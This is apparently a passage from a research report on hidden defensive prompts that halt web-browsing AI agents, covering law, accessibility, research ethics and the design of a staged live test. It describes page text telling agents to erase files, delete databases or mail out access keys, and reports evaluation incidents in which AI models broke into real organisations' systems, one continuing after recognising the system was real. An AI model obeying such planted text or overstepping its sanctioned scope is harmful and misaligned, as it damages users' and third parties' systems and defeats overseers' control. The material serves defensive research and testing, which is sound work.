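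None of these rulings requires sites to admit agents. Amazon began blocking Muse in September, and customers who sent it to the store saw a pop-up saying that using an unauthorised AI agent breaches the conditions they had agreed to. A customer who reads that message knows why the purchase failed and can make it by hand. If a hidden prompt stops the agent instead, the customer may see only an unexplained refusal.

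A restaurant can refuse a delivery company, but it rarely objects when a customer sends a friend to collect a meal. An agent in the customer's own browser resembles the friend, but it also sends pictures of the page to a company with its own interests, so neither side's analogy quite fits. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and comments on McCarthy's article, thinks site operators need the power to fend off hostile attacks but will always claim more power than that. That makes it risky to use a site's terms to decide which agents are benign.

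The choice greatly affects any measurement. Suppose all 990 benign agents in the earlier example are shopping for customers on a site whose terms ban AI agents. If benign status depends on the customers' lawful purpose, AutoGuard prevents 112 benign tasks for every harmful run it halts, but if it depends on the terms, AutoGuard prevents none, because the site has no benign agents.

### People who rely on an agent

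The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported Perplexity's position in court. In *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle*, it warned that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws could also affect screen readers and browser extensions that change a page's spacing or colours for people with disabilities. Many of these tools alter a page without the site's consent, much as an agent acts on a page. The August ruling removed the immediate risk in that court's region, but Amazon's terms still apply to users.

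AI agents may become assistive tools. Researchers have studied voice-controlled shopping agents with people who have visual impairments, because a spoken request can replace a long struggle with a badly labelled page. KILLBENCH counts every failed task equally, so its figures understate the harm to these customers when their agent is halted. A sighted customer can usually finish the order in a few minutes, but a blind customer may have sent the agent because the shop's pages don't work with a screen reader.

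A site operator cannot easily make an exception for people who use agents because of a disability. An agent's requests don't show why its user needs it, and asking customers to declare a disability is intrusive. Dishonest agent operators could also claim any exemption that didn't require proof. The usual fix is to let the user take over when the agent stops, but this fails for the people who most need the agent.

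Amazon's security concerns still matter for blind users, who find current agents hard to supervise. Developers design agents mainly for sighted people, so a blind customer may not notice that an agent has ordered the wrong item or misused a password. This is a good reason to require agents to identify themselves and ask before they spend money, but a weaker reason to halt them, especially with hidden text that a screen reader might read aloud. A site that does halt agents could include in the prompt a phone number or an accessible order form for the agent to pass on to its user. A prompt that allows only a fixed refusal would prevent this.

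## Ethics and law of testing on real services

Amazon and Perplexity could argue about agents in court, but the people affected by a live experiment may never learn that it took place. The researchers therefore have to judge on their behalf which risks are acceptable.

Researchers can test defensive prompts on real services in two ways. In an outbound test, they send harmful agents to other people's websites and record which agents the sites' defences stop. In an own-site test, they put defensive prompts on a website they control and record what strangers' agents do there.

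| | Outbound test | Own-site test |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | The site operator, its users and anyone whose details it holds | Agent operators, users of benign agents, and people who come across the hidden text |
| Who could consent | The site operator, but only for its own systems | Hardly anyone in advance, because the visitors are unknown |
| Deception | The agent poses as an ordinary visitor | The page hides text and may make false claims |
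| What determines the damage | The agent's actions, which the researchers only partly control | The wording, which the researchers choose, and the visiting agent's permissions |

### Who could be hurt, and who could agree to it

An outbound test does most of its harm in the control group, the runs without the defence being tested. Suppose researchers send an agent to copy phone numbers from a real choir's members' page. If the choir's defensive prompt fails, the researchers end up with the members' numbers. They also need runs without the prompt, to learn how often the agent would have succeeded anyway, and in those runs nothing stops it from copying the numbers.

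The choir's secretary can agree to the test, as companies do when they hire people to attack their systems, but can't agree on behalf of every member. Asking permission may also distort the result if the webmaster then watches the server more closely than usual. Companies often avoid this by telling only one or two managers.

A test on the tester's own website does not affect other people's servers. The risk falls on the people who sent the visiting agents, and it depends heavily on what the site tells those agents to do. Asking an agent to name its model does the user almost no harm. Ordering it to stop may leave the user's task unfinished, which matters more if the task was a benefit claim with a deadline. Telling it to delete files could destroy work unrelated to the website.

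Researchers can't ask permission from visitors they haven't identified, and criminals would refuse. Deception is also hard to avoid if the text is hidden, and the text itself may mislead. The legal notice in KILLBENCH states that automated access is prohibited, citing real American, British and European laws. Nobody relied on that claim in a simulation, but on a public page it could be false for many visitors, including customers' shopping agents like those the Ninth Circuit considered in August 2026.

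### Sandboxes, archives and bait

Lee and colleagues avoided these problems by running KILLBENCH in a sandbox of seven websites. The three sites they built contained made-up staff records, invented news articles and a mock electronics shop. Their ethics statement is mostly about publication, because the benchmark includes harmful requests and wording designed to get past a model's safety training. They judge that publishing the benchmark gives attackers little extra help, since similar material is already public, and gives defenders a new way to measure kill switches.

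Khodayari and colleagues studied real websites without intervening in them, and they considered each group the study could affect. They relied mainly on Common Crawl and the Internet Archive to avoid loading small sites' servers with a new crawl. They left out the sites' names so that readers could not single anyone out, and researchers who want the full data must apply and state their purpose. They sent the prompts to the model developers and to two companies that sell filters for AI applications. They don't mention telling the site operators, some of whom may not know that a job advertisement on their platform contains a hidden instruction.

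Reworr and Volkov accepted more risk, because strangers' agents could read and follow their text. Their paper has no ethics section, but the likely harm was small because the decoys had no legitimate users and the requests were harmless. Still, asking for a poem about the visitor's purpose was an attempt to extract the operator's instructions without permission. The official-looking domain names could also have attracted curious people or researchers looking for exposed systems, and their sessions would then have been logged with the attackers'.

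### What the Menlo Report asks of each design

*The Menlo Report* (Kenneally and Dittrich, 2012) adapted American ethical guidelines for medical and behavioural research to information technology. It kept the Belmont Report's (1979) three principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and added respect for law and public interest. It also based the need for ethical scrutiny on whether a project could harm people, rather than on whether it has human subjects. An outbound test that interacts only with a server can still harm the people whose records are stored there.

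Respect for persons usually requires informed consent. Kenneally and Dittrich list four conditions under which an ethics board can waive it: the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the researchers explain the research to them afterwards where appropriate.

An own-site test that only asks agents to identify themselves could probably meet all four conditions. A test that orders agents to stop is harder to approve, because the board would have to know what visitors' agents are doing. Researchers can limit the harm by choosing a site such as a local history page, where agents are unlikely to be doing something as important as ordering medicine. An outbound test on real records fails the first condition. It would also have trouble meeting the third, because websites usually list a contact address and the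 researchers could ask for permission.

Kenneally and Dittrich suggest that a service provider may sometimes consent for customers whom researchers cannot reach. For example, an agent developer such as Perplexity could agree to let its shopping agents encounter test prompts. This consent would cover some benign agents, but not private agents built by attackers.

**Beneficence** means weighing possible harm to individuals against the benefit to society, not to the researchers. Kenneally and Dittrich suggest comparing the risk with what people experience in normal use of the technology, and preparing a list of whom to notify if something goes wrong. A mild request hidden in a page adds little risk to a web that already contains thousands of such requests. A prompt like AutoGuard, which stopped most benign tasks in KILLBENCH, goes far beyond what users normally expect from a website.

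**Justice** concerns who bears the burden of a test. Kenneally and Dittrich reject convenience as a reason for choosing research subjects, which would rule out picking a volunteer-run forum for an outbound test just because its weak security makes it an easy target. In an own-site test, the burden may fall mostly on blind people, who can hear the hidden text through a screen reader or depend on the agent that the text stops.

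**Respect for law and public interest** requires researchers to check which laws apply, publish their methods and take responsibility for the results. Kenneally and Dittrich also warn that ethics boards often lack technical expertise and may wrongly treat risky computer research as exempt from review. Something similar happened at the University of Minnesota.

### Minnesota and Zurich

In 2020 two Minnesota researchers, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested whether the volunteers and professionals who maintain Linux, the open-source operating system, would notice deliberate flaws in submitted code. They sent a few faulty patches under false names and, by their account, warned the maintainers before any of the flawed code could enter the system. The university's ethics board had decided that the study was not research on humans.

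The experiment became a scandal in April 2021, when maintainers suspected that a new batch of poor patches from the same group was another test. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, barred the university from contributing. Developers could no longer assume that its earlier contributions were honest work, so they reviewed more than 400 of them, nearly all of which were honest. In an open letter of apology, the researchers wrote that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have looked out for the faulty patches. They withdrew their paper.

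Researchers at the University of Zurich went further in deceiving people. Between late 2024 and early 2025 they posted well over a thousand AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where members invite others to change their minds, without disclosing that a model had written them. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators reported in April 2025 that some comments were written as if by a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The researchers argued that disclosure would have ruined the experiment, and said they had checked each comment for harm before posting it.

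The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The committee said it would coordinate with online communities before such studies in future.

Both groups entered a place that other people ran and broke its norms, because asking first would have weakened the result. An outbound test without permission would do the same. An own-site test involves the same deception but no intrusion, so the two cases are weaker arguments against it. It can still break the host's rules, as Monperrus found when someone reported the hidden text on his pages.

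### When test agents attacked real systems

An AI agent chooses its own steps, so researchers have less control over it than the University of Minnesota researchers had over the patches they sent to the Linux kernel. In 2026, two organisations found that agents under evaluation had attacked real targets.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden string. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open.

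The most serious incident began because the fictional company had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs, the model obtained passwords and similar credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. In another exercise, a different model published a malicious software package, believing it was still in the simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, including one at a security company the model had not known about.

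The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar event. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. Researchers who run an outbound test therefore can't count on the site to tell them if their agent causes harm.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a similar problem on 28 July 2026. It had given agents a hacking challenge and run it 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, the agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, 19 times in total:

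10 ÷ 122 ≈ 8% of runs

Unlike Anthropic, AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks, and that 17 of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

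AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and mentions no known harm. The institute's security team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

The 8% comes from one exercise and would differ with other tasks and models. It is still a better guide to an outbound test than Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006 runs, because AISI's agents had the open internet access that an outbound test requires. Researchers planning 500 such runs would have to expect an agent to go beyond its target in dozens of them.

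Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had stated which systems were in scope. Such instructions are easy to add and worth including, but they work only if the model follows them. Anthropic also calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

### Unauthorised access

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. In a 2022 dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, the Ninth Circuit held that copying pages open to everyone probably isn't access without authorisation. An outbound test that reads public pages may therefore be lawful under the act, at least in that court's region. A test that exploits a security hole or logs in with someone else's password would almost certainly violate it. A site operator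 can also sue for breach of the site's terms, and LinkedIn later won on that ground.

Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. Researchers must design the work to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to improve security. An outbound test fits the policy poorly, because its agents attempt something harmful and a page's failure to stop an agent may not be a security flaw. The policy also doesn't prevent state prosecutors from bringing charges or private companies from suing.

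In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised, even if no damage follows. The act contained no defence for good-faith researchers in December 2025, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one. University approval does not provide a defence either. Kenneally and Dittrich point out that researchers with a waiver of consent may still break laws that require the owner's permission.

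Testing on the researchers' own site raises fewer of these questions, because the agents come to the researchers' server, but it may raise privacy questions. Server logs contain IP addresses, and a model that reveals its instructions when asked could also reveal its user's name, address or the medical purpose of its task. European and British data protection law would then apply to anyone who stored the reply.

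### Striking back at an attacker's machine

In both countries, a site operator under attack has no general right to break into the attacker's computer. Members of the US Congress proposed a limited exception for victims in 2017 and 2019, but neither bill became law. Mantis's counterattack mode and NebuSec's booby-trapped files both run the defender's code on the visitor's machine, so anyone who uses them on a public server takes a legal risk, even if the visitor is a criminal.

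The visitor may also not be who the defender thinks it is, because attackers often work through hijacked computers. In the Anthropic incidents, an organisation that struck back would have attacked machines running a safety evaluation. A defender can record the attack and block the address without knowing whose machine it is.

### When a prompt damages a visitor's system

Some public web pages already contain instructions for AI agents to do damage. Examples from Khodayari and colleagues include instructions to erase the files on the agent's machine, to delete a database, and to send secret access keys to an email address. Some are probably jokes, but an agent with enough permissions could carry them out.

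US law makes it a crime to knowingly transmit "information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. An instruction to erase files could fit those words, so a prosecution would depend largely on whether the author meant the instruction to work. If the author had only told an agent to stop, and the agent corrupted a file while shutting down, the damage would not be intentional. The agent's operator could still sue for negligence.

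British law is stricter, because recklessness about damage can be enough for an offence under the Computer Misuse Act. The offence also covers a person who causes someone else's computer to do the damaging act. A site operator who published an instruction to delete files, knowing that some agents obey such text, would have a weak defence.

No court appears to have ruled yet on damage that an agent did because of text in a page. The site operator could argue that the agent's operator chose to let a model act on whatever it read. That argument is reasonable if a harmless notice had a freak effect, but much weaker if the author wrote the text to destroy data. Orders to stop carry the least legal risk, because they leave the visitor's computer unchanged and site operators are generally free to turn visitors away. Prompts that waste the agent operator's money carry a risk between these two, which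 probably grows with the amount wasted.

A test can affect systems other than its intended target. The package from Anthropic's model was intended for a fictional company, but it ran on real systems because the model had left it in a public place. A damaging prompt on a public page would likewise affect any agent that followed it, including one working for a customer.

### Is live testing worth the risk?

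Site operators are already running uncontrolled experiments on strangers' agents, and nobody counts the tasks they disrupt. A research team that used mild wording, kept careful records and published the results would add little to this disruption. It could also measure what a simulation leaves out, such as how many visiting agents receive a prompt at all. Lee and colleagues note that governments have begun to call for kill switches without evidence that they work, and argue that requiring them on this basis gives false reassurance. Kenneally and Dittrich warn that refusing every risk would discourage useful research.

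A live test may teach very little. Palisade's decoys flagged only 14 possible agents, and nobody could confirm who was behind them. If a test can't distinguish an agent that obeyed an instruction from one that lost its connection, an ethics board has no benefit to weigh against the harm. Published results also help agent operators prepare. As the Minnesota case showed, lost trust can harm people who had no part in the experiment.

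These arguments support testing on one's own site with harmless, reversible requests, provided that the log clearly records when an agent obeys. Testing an order to stop needs a stronger justification and a site where a failed visit does little harm. It also needs a rule for ending the experiment if it disrupts benign agents more than expected.

Sending test agents to sites that haven't agreed to it is much harder to justify, because researchers can send the same agents to a public site of their own, where they know which visits are harmful and no one else's data is at stake. To test a particular company's defences, they can ask the company for permission and use test accounts instead of real customers' records.

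Neither design should use prompts that do damage. An agent that would follow a page's instruction to erase its operator's files would almost certainly also follow an instruction to request a harmless address, so testers can measure obedience just as well with the harmless instruction.

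## How a live test could be designed

A hypothetical county museum wants to keep agents from harvesting its volunteers' phone numbers and is willing to test a defensive prompt on its own website. The site also sells tickets, and some customers send agents to buy them. The museum could run the test in four stages and start each new stage only if the prompt still looks useful and safe.

1. Testers try many wordings against many agents on a simulated site.
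2. They install the best wording on a private copy of the museum's own site.
3. They add it to the live site and send enrolled agents there, meaning agents whose operators have agreed to take part.
4. They let the live site show the prompt to unknown visitors.

### What a simulated site can predict

Agents tend to do better on simulated sites than on live ones. The closest comparison comes from *WebHarbor* (2026), a set of 153 working reconstructions of real websites. Four agents scored between 4.4 and 18.8 percentage points higher on the reconstructions of 15 popular sites than on the live originals. *WebHarbor* attributes the gap to out-of-date tasks and restricted access on the live web.

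The four agents ranked in the same order on the live sites and the reconstructions, so a simulated site may be good enough for choosing between two wordings. The two rankings would match by chance only one time in 24. However, the gaps between agents changed a lot. GPT-5.1 trailed a large Qwen model by 10.5 points on the live sites but by only 1.7 on the reconstructions.

Other published gaps have less to do with simulation. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks and most other agents about 30%, although developers had reported success rates near 90% on an older benchmark, WebVoyager. Both benchmarks use live sites, but WebVoyager's tasks were easier, and its automatic judge often counted a task as completed when the agent falsely reported success. A simple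 program that searched Google and opened one result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks.

None of these studies put a defensive prompt in the pages, so nobody knows how halt rates change between simulated and live sites. The rate could be lower on live sites because agents that get stuck early never reach the prompt, or higher because agents that are already struggling may give up more readily.

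The simulated stage can show which wordings work at all, and against which models. KILLBENCH would be enough for this stage if the testers added repeated runs and more harnesses. The harness can matter more than the model. On *WebHarbor*'s test tasks, switching from one harness to another raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 26.9% to 79.7% and cut GPT-4.1's from 26.4% to 1.0%.

### A private copy of the real site

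The museum can copy its own templates, server software and settings, and replace the real records with invented ones. Outside researchers would have to rebuild the site, which is difficult. In a pilot for *WebHarbor*, coding agents rebuilt 26 websites, of which 13 had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow functions. A button that doesn't respond can end an agent's run, just as a defensive prompt can.

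On the private copy, testers can check whether the museum's publishing software strips out the hidden text and which harnesses pass it to the model. They can also ask screen reader users to buy a ticket and say what they heard.

The copy should include the interruptions and faults of a live site. *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark of generated websites, adds the pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays that simulated sites usually lack. *WAREX* (2025) places a program between the agent and an existing benchmark to introduce common web failures, which sharply reduced agents' performance. The museum's testers need failures like these to check their own records. If they break a page on purpose in sessions without the prompt, their analysis should not count the failures as halts.

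A private copy of the museum's site cannot show who visits the live site or how often. It may also lack the bot protection that an outside company runs in front of the live server.

### Enrolled agents on the live site

Some enrolled agents have harmless tasks, such as reserving two tickets for Saturday or checking whether the café is open. Others are mock-harmful and are told to collect every volunteer's phone number. The museum creates a separate directory of invented volunteers for these agents, so no real person's details are at risk. Because the testers know every agent's purpose, they have the ground truth that a normal server log lacks.

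Tasks that end in an order or a message need a further safeguard. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites, and their software blocked only the final request, such as the one that submits an order. The block worked in all 153 runs that people carried out to check it. An agent might complete the task by a different route, though, so the museum's server should also cancel anything that an enrolled account submits. Given the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, testers should also restrict the agents' internet access to the museum's site.

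On live sites, it is hard to tell whether the defensive prompt stopped an agent, because agents often fail for other reasons. The best model that Zhang and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Bot protection blocked many runs, and in others the agent refused a harmless task or stopped before the last step. *WebHarbor* found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web. Testers therefore need a control group of agents that visit the same pages without the prompt, and should record blocked sessions separately.

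Delivery, compliance and prevented harm each need their own measure:

| Measure | Enrolled agents | Unknown traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Search each model's recorded input for the prompt | The log shows only that the server sent the page |
| Compliance | Check the transcript for a stop after the prompt arrives | Count requests for a harmless address that appears only in the prompt |
| Prevented harm | Compare how many invented phone numbers agents collect with and without the prompt | Compare how much mail reaches invented addresses planted in the pages |

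A test with enrolled agents cannot show how real harvesters behave, because mock-harmful agents have no money at stake and their operators have agreed to the museum's rules.

### Unknown traffic

At first, the prompt for unknown visitors should only ask an agent to request a harmless address. If this causes no problems, the museum can try a prompt that tells agents to stop, but only on the volunteer directory, which few ticket-buying agents visit.

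The museum could measure harm by having the server add a different invented email address to each copy of the directory it sends. If a message later arrives at one of these addresses, somebody has probably harvested the copy containing it, and the log shows whether that copy also contained the prompt. The addresses can forward to the museum's office so that anyone who writes in good faith gets a reply. This method misses harvesters who never write to the addresses, but the museum does not need to identify any visitor.

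Unknown traffic can show whether the prompt changes what happens on the site overall, but not why a particular visitor left or whether its model received the text.

### Deciding which visitors get the prompt

The server should choose at random which visitors receive the prompt and run both versions of the page at the same time. Comparing one month with the next would be unreliable because live sites change. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) warns that agents' results on live benchmarks may vary from run to run and calls for stricter procedures.

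A third group could receive neutral text of the same length in the same place, to help distinguish halting from confusion. Lee and colleagues suggest two other designs for the same purpose, which they lacked the resources to use in KILLBENCH. One runs every task twice, with and without the prompt. The other uses an instrumental variable, something that changes whether an agent receives the prompt but affects the outcome in no other way.

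The server's random choice can serve as that variable. If mock-harmful agents finish the job in 60% of control sessions and 48% of prompt sessions, the prompt lowers harm by 12 points overall. If only half of the agents in the prompt group received the text, its effect on those agents was:

12 ÷ 0.5 = 24 points

Comparing the agents that received the text with those that didn't would give the wrong answer, because the two groups run in different harnesses. The calculation still doesn't distinguish halting from confusion, so the neutral text is worth including.

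The museum also has to decide what the server assigns:

| Unit of assignment | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Page view | Gives the most units | One agent may get the prompt on some pages and not on others |
| Session | Usually matches one task | An operator who starts again gets a new draw |
| Signed identity | Hard to fake | Few agents sign their requests, and one company's key may cover all its users |
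| Network address | Stays the same when a visitor deletes cookies | Many people can share an address, and one operator can rent hundreds |

Assigning enrolled agents to test groups by session works well, because the testers know which sessions belong to the same operator. For unknown traffic, assigning by network address is probably the least bad choice, with each address staying in its group throughout the test.

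Another option is to switch the prompt on and off for everyone in alternating periods. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) notes that this works less well when people's activity spans several periods. If the prompt is on for Monday and off for Tuesday, a harvester whose agent halts on Monday may succeed on Tuesday. AI services could also give a model a stored copy of Monday's page, including the prompt, on Tuesday. The museum would have to discard a few days of data after each switch.

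*On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that heavy users can make the result of a short online experiment differ from the effect after full release. One harvester who sends 5,000 sessions could outweigh everyone else, so the museum should count each address once or cap the number of sessions it counts from each.

### When a stopped operator returns under a new identity

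Advertisers face a similar problem when one person owns several devices or deletes cookies. *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform* (2017) describes contamination as the case where some of a consumer's identifiers fall into the test group and others into the control group. What happens to one identifier then affects the results for another.

In the museum's test, the prompt would cause contamination, because an operator whose agent halts has a reason to come back from another address. In an example with 400 harvesters, the server assigns each identity to the prompt or control group with equal probability. The prompt halts half of the agents that receive it, every agent in the control group succeeds, and a harvester who fails tries once more under a new identity.

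- 200 harvesters start in the control group, and all succeed.
- 200 start in the prompt group, where 100 succeed and 100 fail.
- Of the 100 who return, 50 land in the control group and succeed. The other 50 receive the prompt again, and 25 succeed.

In total, 375 of the 400 get the phone numbers. The apparent effect depends on what the museum counts:

| What the museum compares | With the prompt | Without it | Apparent fall |
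|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 125 of 250 succeed | 250 of 250 | 50% |
| Harvesters, by the group they started in | 175 of 200 succeed | 200 of 200 | 12.5% |
| Everyone gets the prompt, against nobody | 300 of 400 succeed | 400 of 400 | 25% |

The museum needs to know the difference in the last row, which *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) calls the total treatment effect. In the example, counting sessions gives twice this difference, and counting harvesters by their first group gives half of it.

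*The Identity Fragmentation Bias* (Lin and Misra, 2020) derives the bias mathematically for advertising. If every device has the same chance of showing the advert, the measured effect shrinks by a factor equal to the number of identities per person, so multiplying by that number corrects it. In general, the estimate can be too high or too low, even in a randomised experiment. The museum can't use this correction, because harvesters take on new identities in response to the prompt.

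The museum can deal with this in the enrolled stage by letting some mock-harmful operators return under new addresses and keeping all of an operator's identities in one group. With unknown traffic, it can give the prompt to a share of addresses and raise that share in steps. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) uses the phases of a gradual release like this to test whether participants affect one another. In the example, if nobody returned after a failure, successes would fall in a straight line as the share rose. With returning harvesters, successes fall from 400 to 375 when half of identities get the prompt and to 300 when all do.

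Comparing the numbers of new and returning visitors in the two groups gives another check. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes an experiment in which the two groups had significantly different numbers of returning users from the second day onward. At the museum, an uneven split among new addresses would suggest a fault in the random assignment. A shortage of returning addresses in the prompt group would suggest that visitors had stopped coming or had switched to a different address.

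The fingerprints that Pasquini and colleagues developed might link a new address to one whose agent has just halted. They can't prove that both addresses have the same operator, because many operators use the same popular combinations of model and harness.

### How many sessions the test needs

Let *p*₁ be the share of harmless sessions that succeed without the prompt and *p*₂ the share that succeed with it. The number of sessions needed in each group is approximately:

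*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 79% to 77%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.1659 + 0.1771) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 6,700

Larger effects need far fewer sessions:

| Change the museum wants to detect | Sessions per group |
|---|---|
| Harmless completions fall from 79% to 77% | 6,700 |
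| Harmless completions fall from 79% to 74% | 1,100 |
| Harmless completions fall from 79% to 69% | 300 |
| Mock-harmful completions fall from 60% to 46% | 200 |

Most of the budget therefore goes on showing that the prompt does little damage to harmless agents. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), running the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web cost $171 with one set-up and $1,610 with another, although the cheaper one was slightly more accurate. At those rates, two groups of 6,700 sessions each would cost roughly $7,600 to $72,000.

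Running each task both with and without the prompt can reduce the number of sessions needed. If the two runs have different outcomes in 12% of pairs, the museum needs about 2,400 pairs, or 4,800 sessions instead of 13,400. The size of the reduction depends on how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at the same task, which a pilot can measure. The completion rate from the pilot should also replace the 79%, which is GPT-5.2's rate on KILLBENCH's simulated sites and may be too high for a live one.

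Scoring errors can undo these savings. The automatic judge that Xue and colleagues built agreed with people about 85% of the time. If a judge is wrong in 15% of sessions, equally often for successes and failures, a real fall of 2 points appears as 1.4 points, and the museum needs about 17,000 sessions per group. Instead of relying on a judge, the museum should check its own database for the ticket reservation.

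The expected benefit comes from delivery and compliance together. AutoGuard halted an average of 47.1% of the KILLBENCH runs that reached it. If half of the sessions on the museum's site received such a prompt and agents complied at the same rate:

0.5 × 0.471 ≈ 24% of sessions halted

This is only a planning figure, so the enrolled stage has to measure both steps in the same sessions.

Small losses are hard to detect in unknown traffic. If one visit in a thousand comes from a harmless agent, the museum would need 13.4 million visits to collect 13,400 agent sessions, even if it could recognise every one. Assigning sessions by address raises the number further, because sessions from the same address tend to have similar outcomes. The usual multiplier is 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of sessions per address and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20 sessions per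 address and a correlation of 0.05, the museum would need almost twice as many sessions.

For rare events, such as a person obeying the hidden text, the test may record no cases at all. That doesn't mean the risk is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no events in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

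*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, if 30 screen-reader users buy tickets and none obeys the text, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. With 3,000 users, it could be as high as about 0.1%. The rule assumes independent trials, so 3,000 visits by the same 30 people would not count as 3,000 independent trials.

### A red team that knows the defence

Some of the mock-harmful operators should form a red team, a group whose job is to defeat the prompt. Its members should not have written the prompt but should know its wording, where it appears and how the test works. They can change the agent's instructions, model, harness and address, and try again after a failure. This simulates the most prepared harvester the museum is likely to face.

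The team should start on the private copy, where it can fail as often as it likes with little consequence. If a line of extra instructions defeats the prompt within an hour, the museum has no reason to put the prompt on the live site. A prompt that survives moves to the enrolled stage, where the same team attacks it. The museum should report the team's results separately from those of ordinary mock-harmful agents, along with the time and money the team needed for its first success.

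A good result also becomes outdated as models change, so the museum should repeat a smaller test after each major model release. About 1,000 sessions would be enough, with 200 mock-harmful and 300 harmless sessions in each group. While the previous model is still available, the museum should run it alongside the new one. If both models halt less often than before, the cause is probably a change to the site.

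The tasks also need checking before each retest. Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from a 2023 benchmark and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. If the museum has moved its ticket page, testers may conclude that the prompt stopped an agent that couldn't find the page. The museum should retest after any redesign, because a new page template can change how the prompt reaches agents even when the models stay the same.

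### When to stop, and what to publish

The museum should write its stopping rules before the first enrolled session. One rule could be to compare harmless completions after 300 sessions per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall. The test should end immediately if, for example, an enrolled agent acts on another website or a member of the public follows the hidden text.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. With five checks and a 5% threshold each time, a harmless prompt has about a 14% chance of failing at least one. This is acceptable for a safety rule, because a false alarm only interrupts the test. A claim that the prompt works needs a stricter threshold, such as 1% at each of the five checks.

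The museum should publish its design and planned analysis before the test starts, and the results whatever they are. Reporting failures is especially useful because other site operators could otherwise repeat them. The report should include wordings that were tried on the simulated site but never used on the live one, the red team's successful methods, complaints from visitors and any reason for stopping early.

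The exact wording of a prompt still in use is more sensitive, because it would let operators filter the text without visiting the site. Unlike Khodayari and colleagues, who released prompts without site names, the museum could give its name but hold back the wording for a few months. In the meantime it could release:

- the test code, the harness settings and the session records, with a placeholder where the prompt appeared
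- a substitute prompt that had a similar effect on the simulated site, so that others can run the whole procedure
- a cryptographic hash of the real prompt, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text and so proves later that the museum did not rewrite it

Researchers who want to repeat the original test could ask for the prompt's wording and agree not to pass it on. When the museum replaces the prompt, it can publish the old one.
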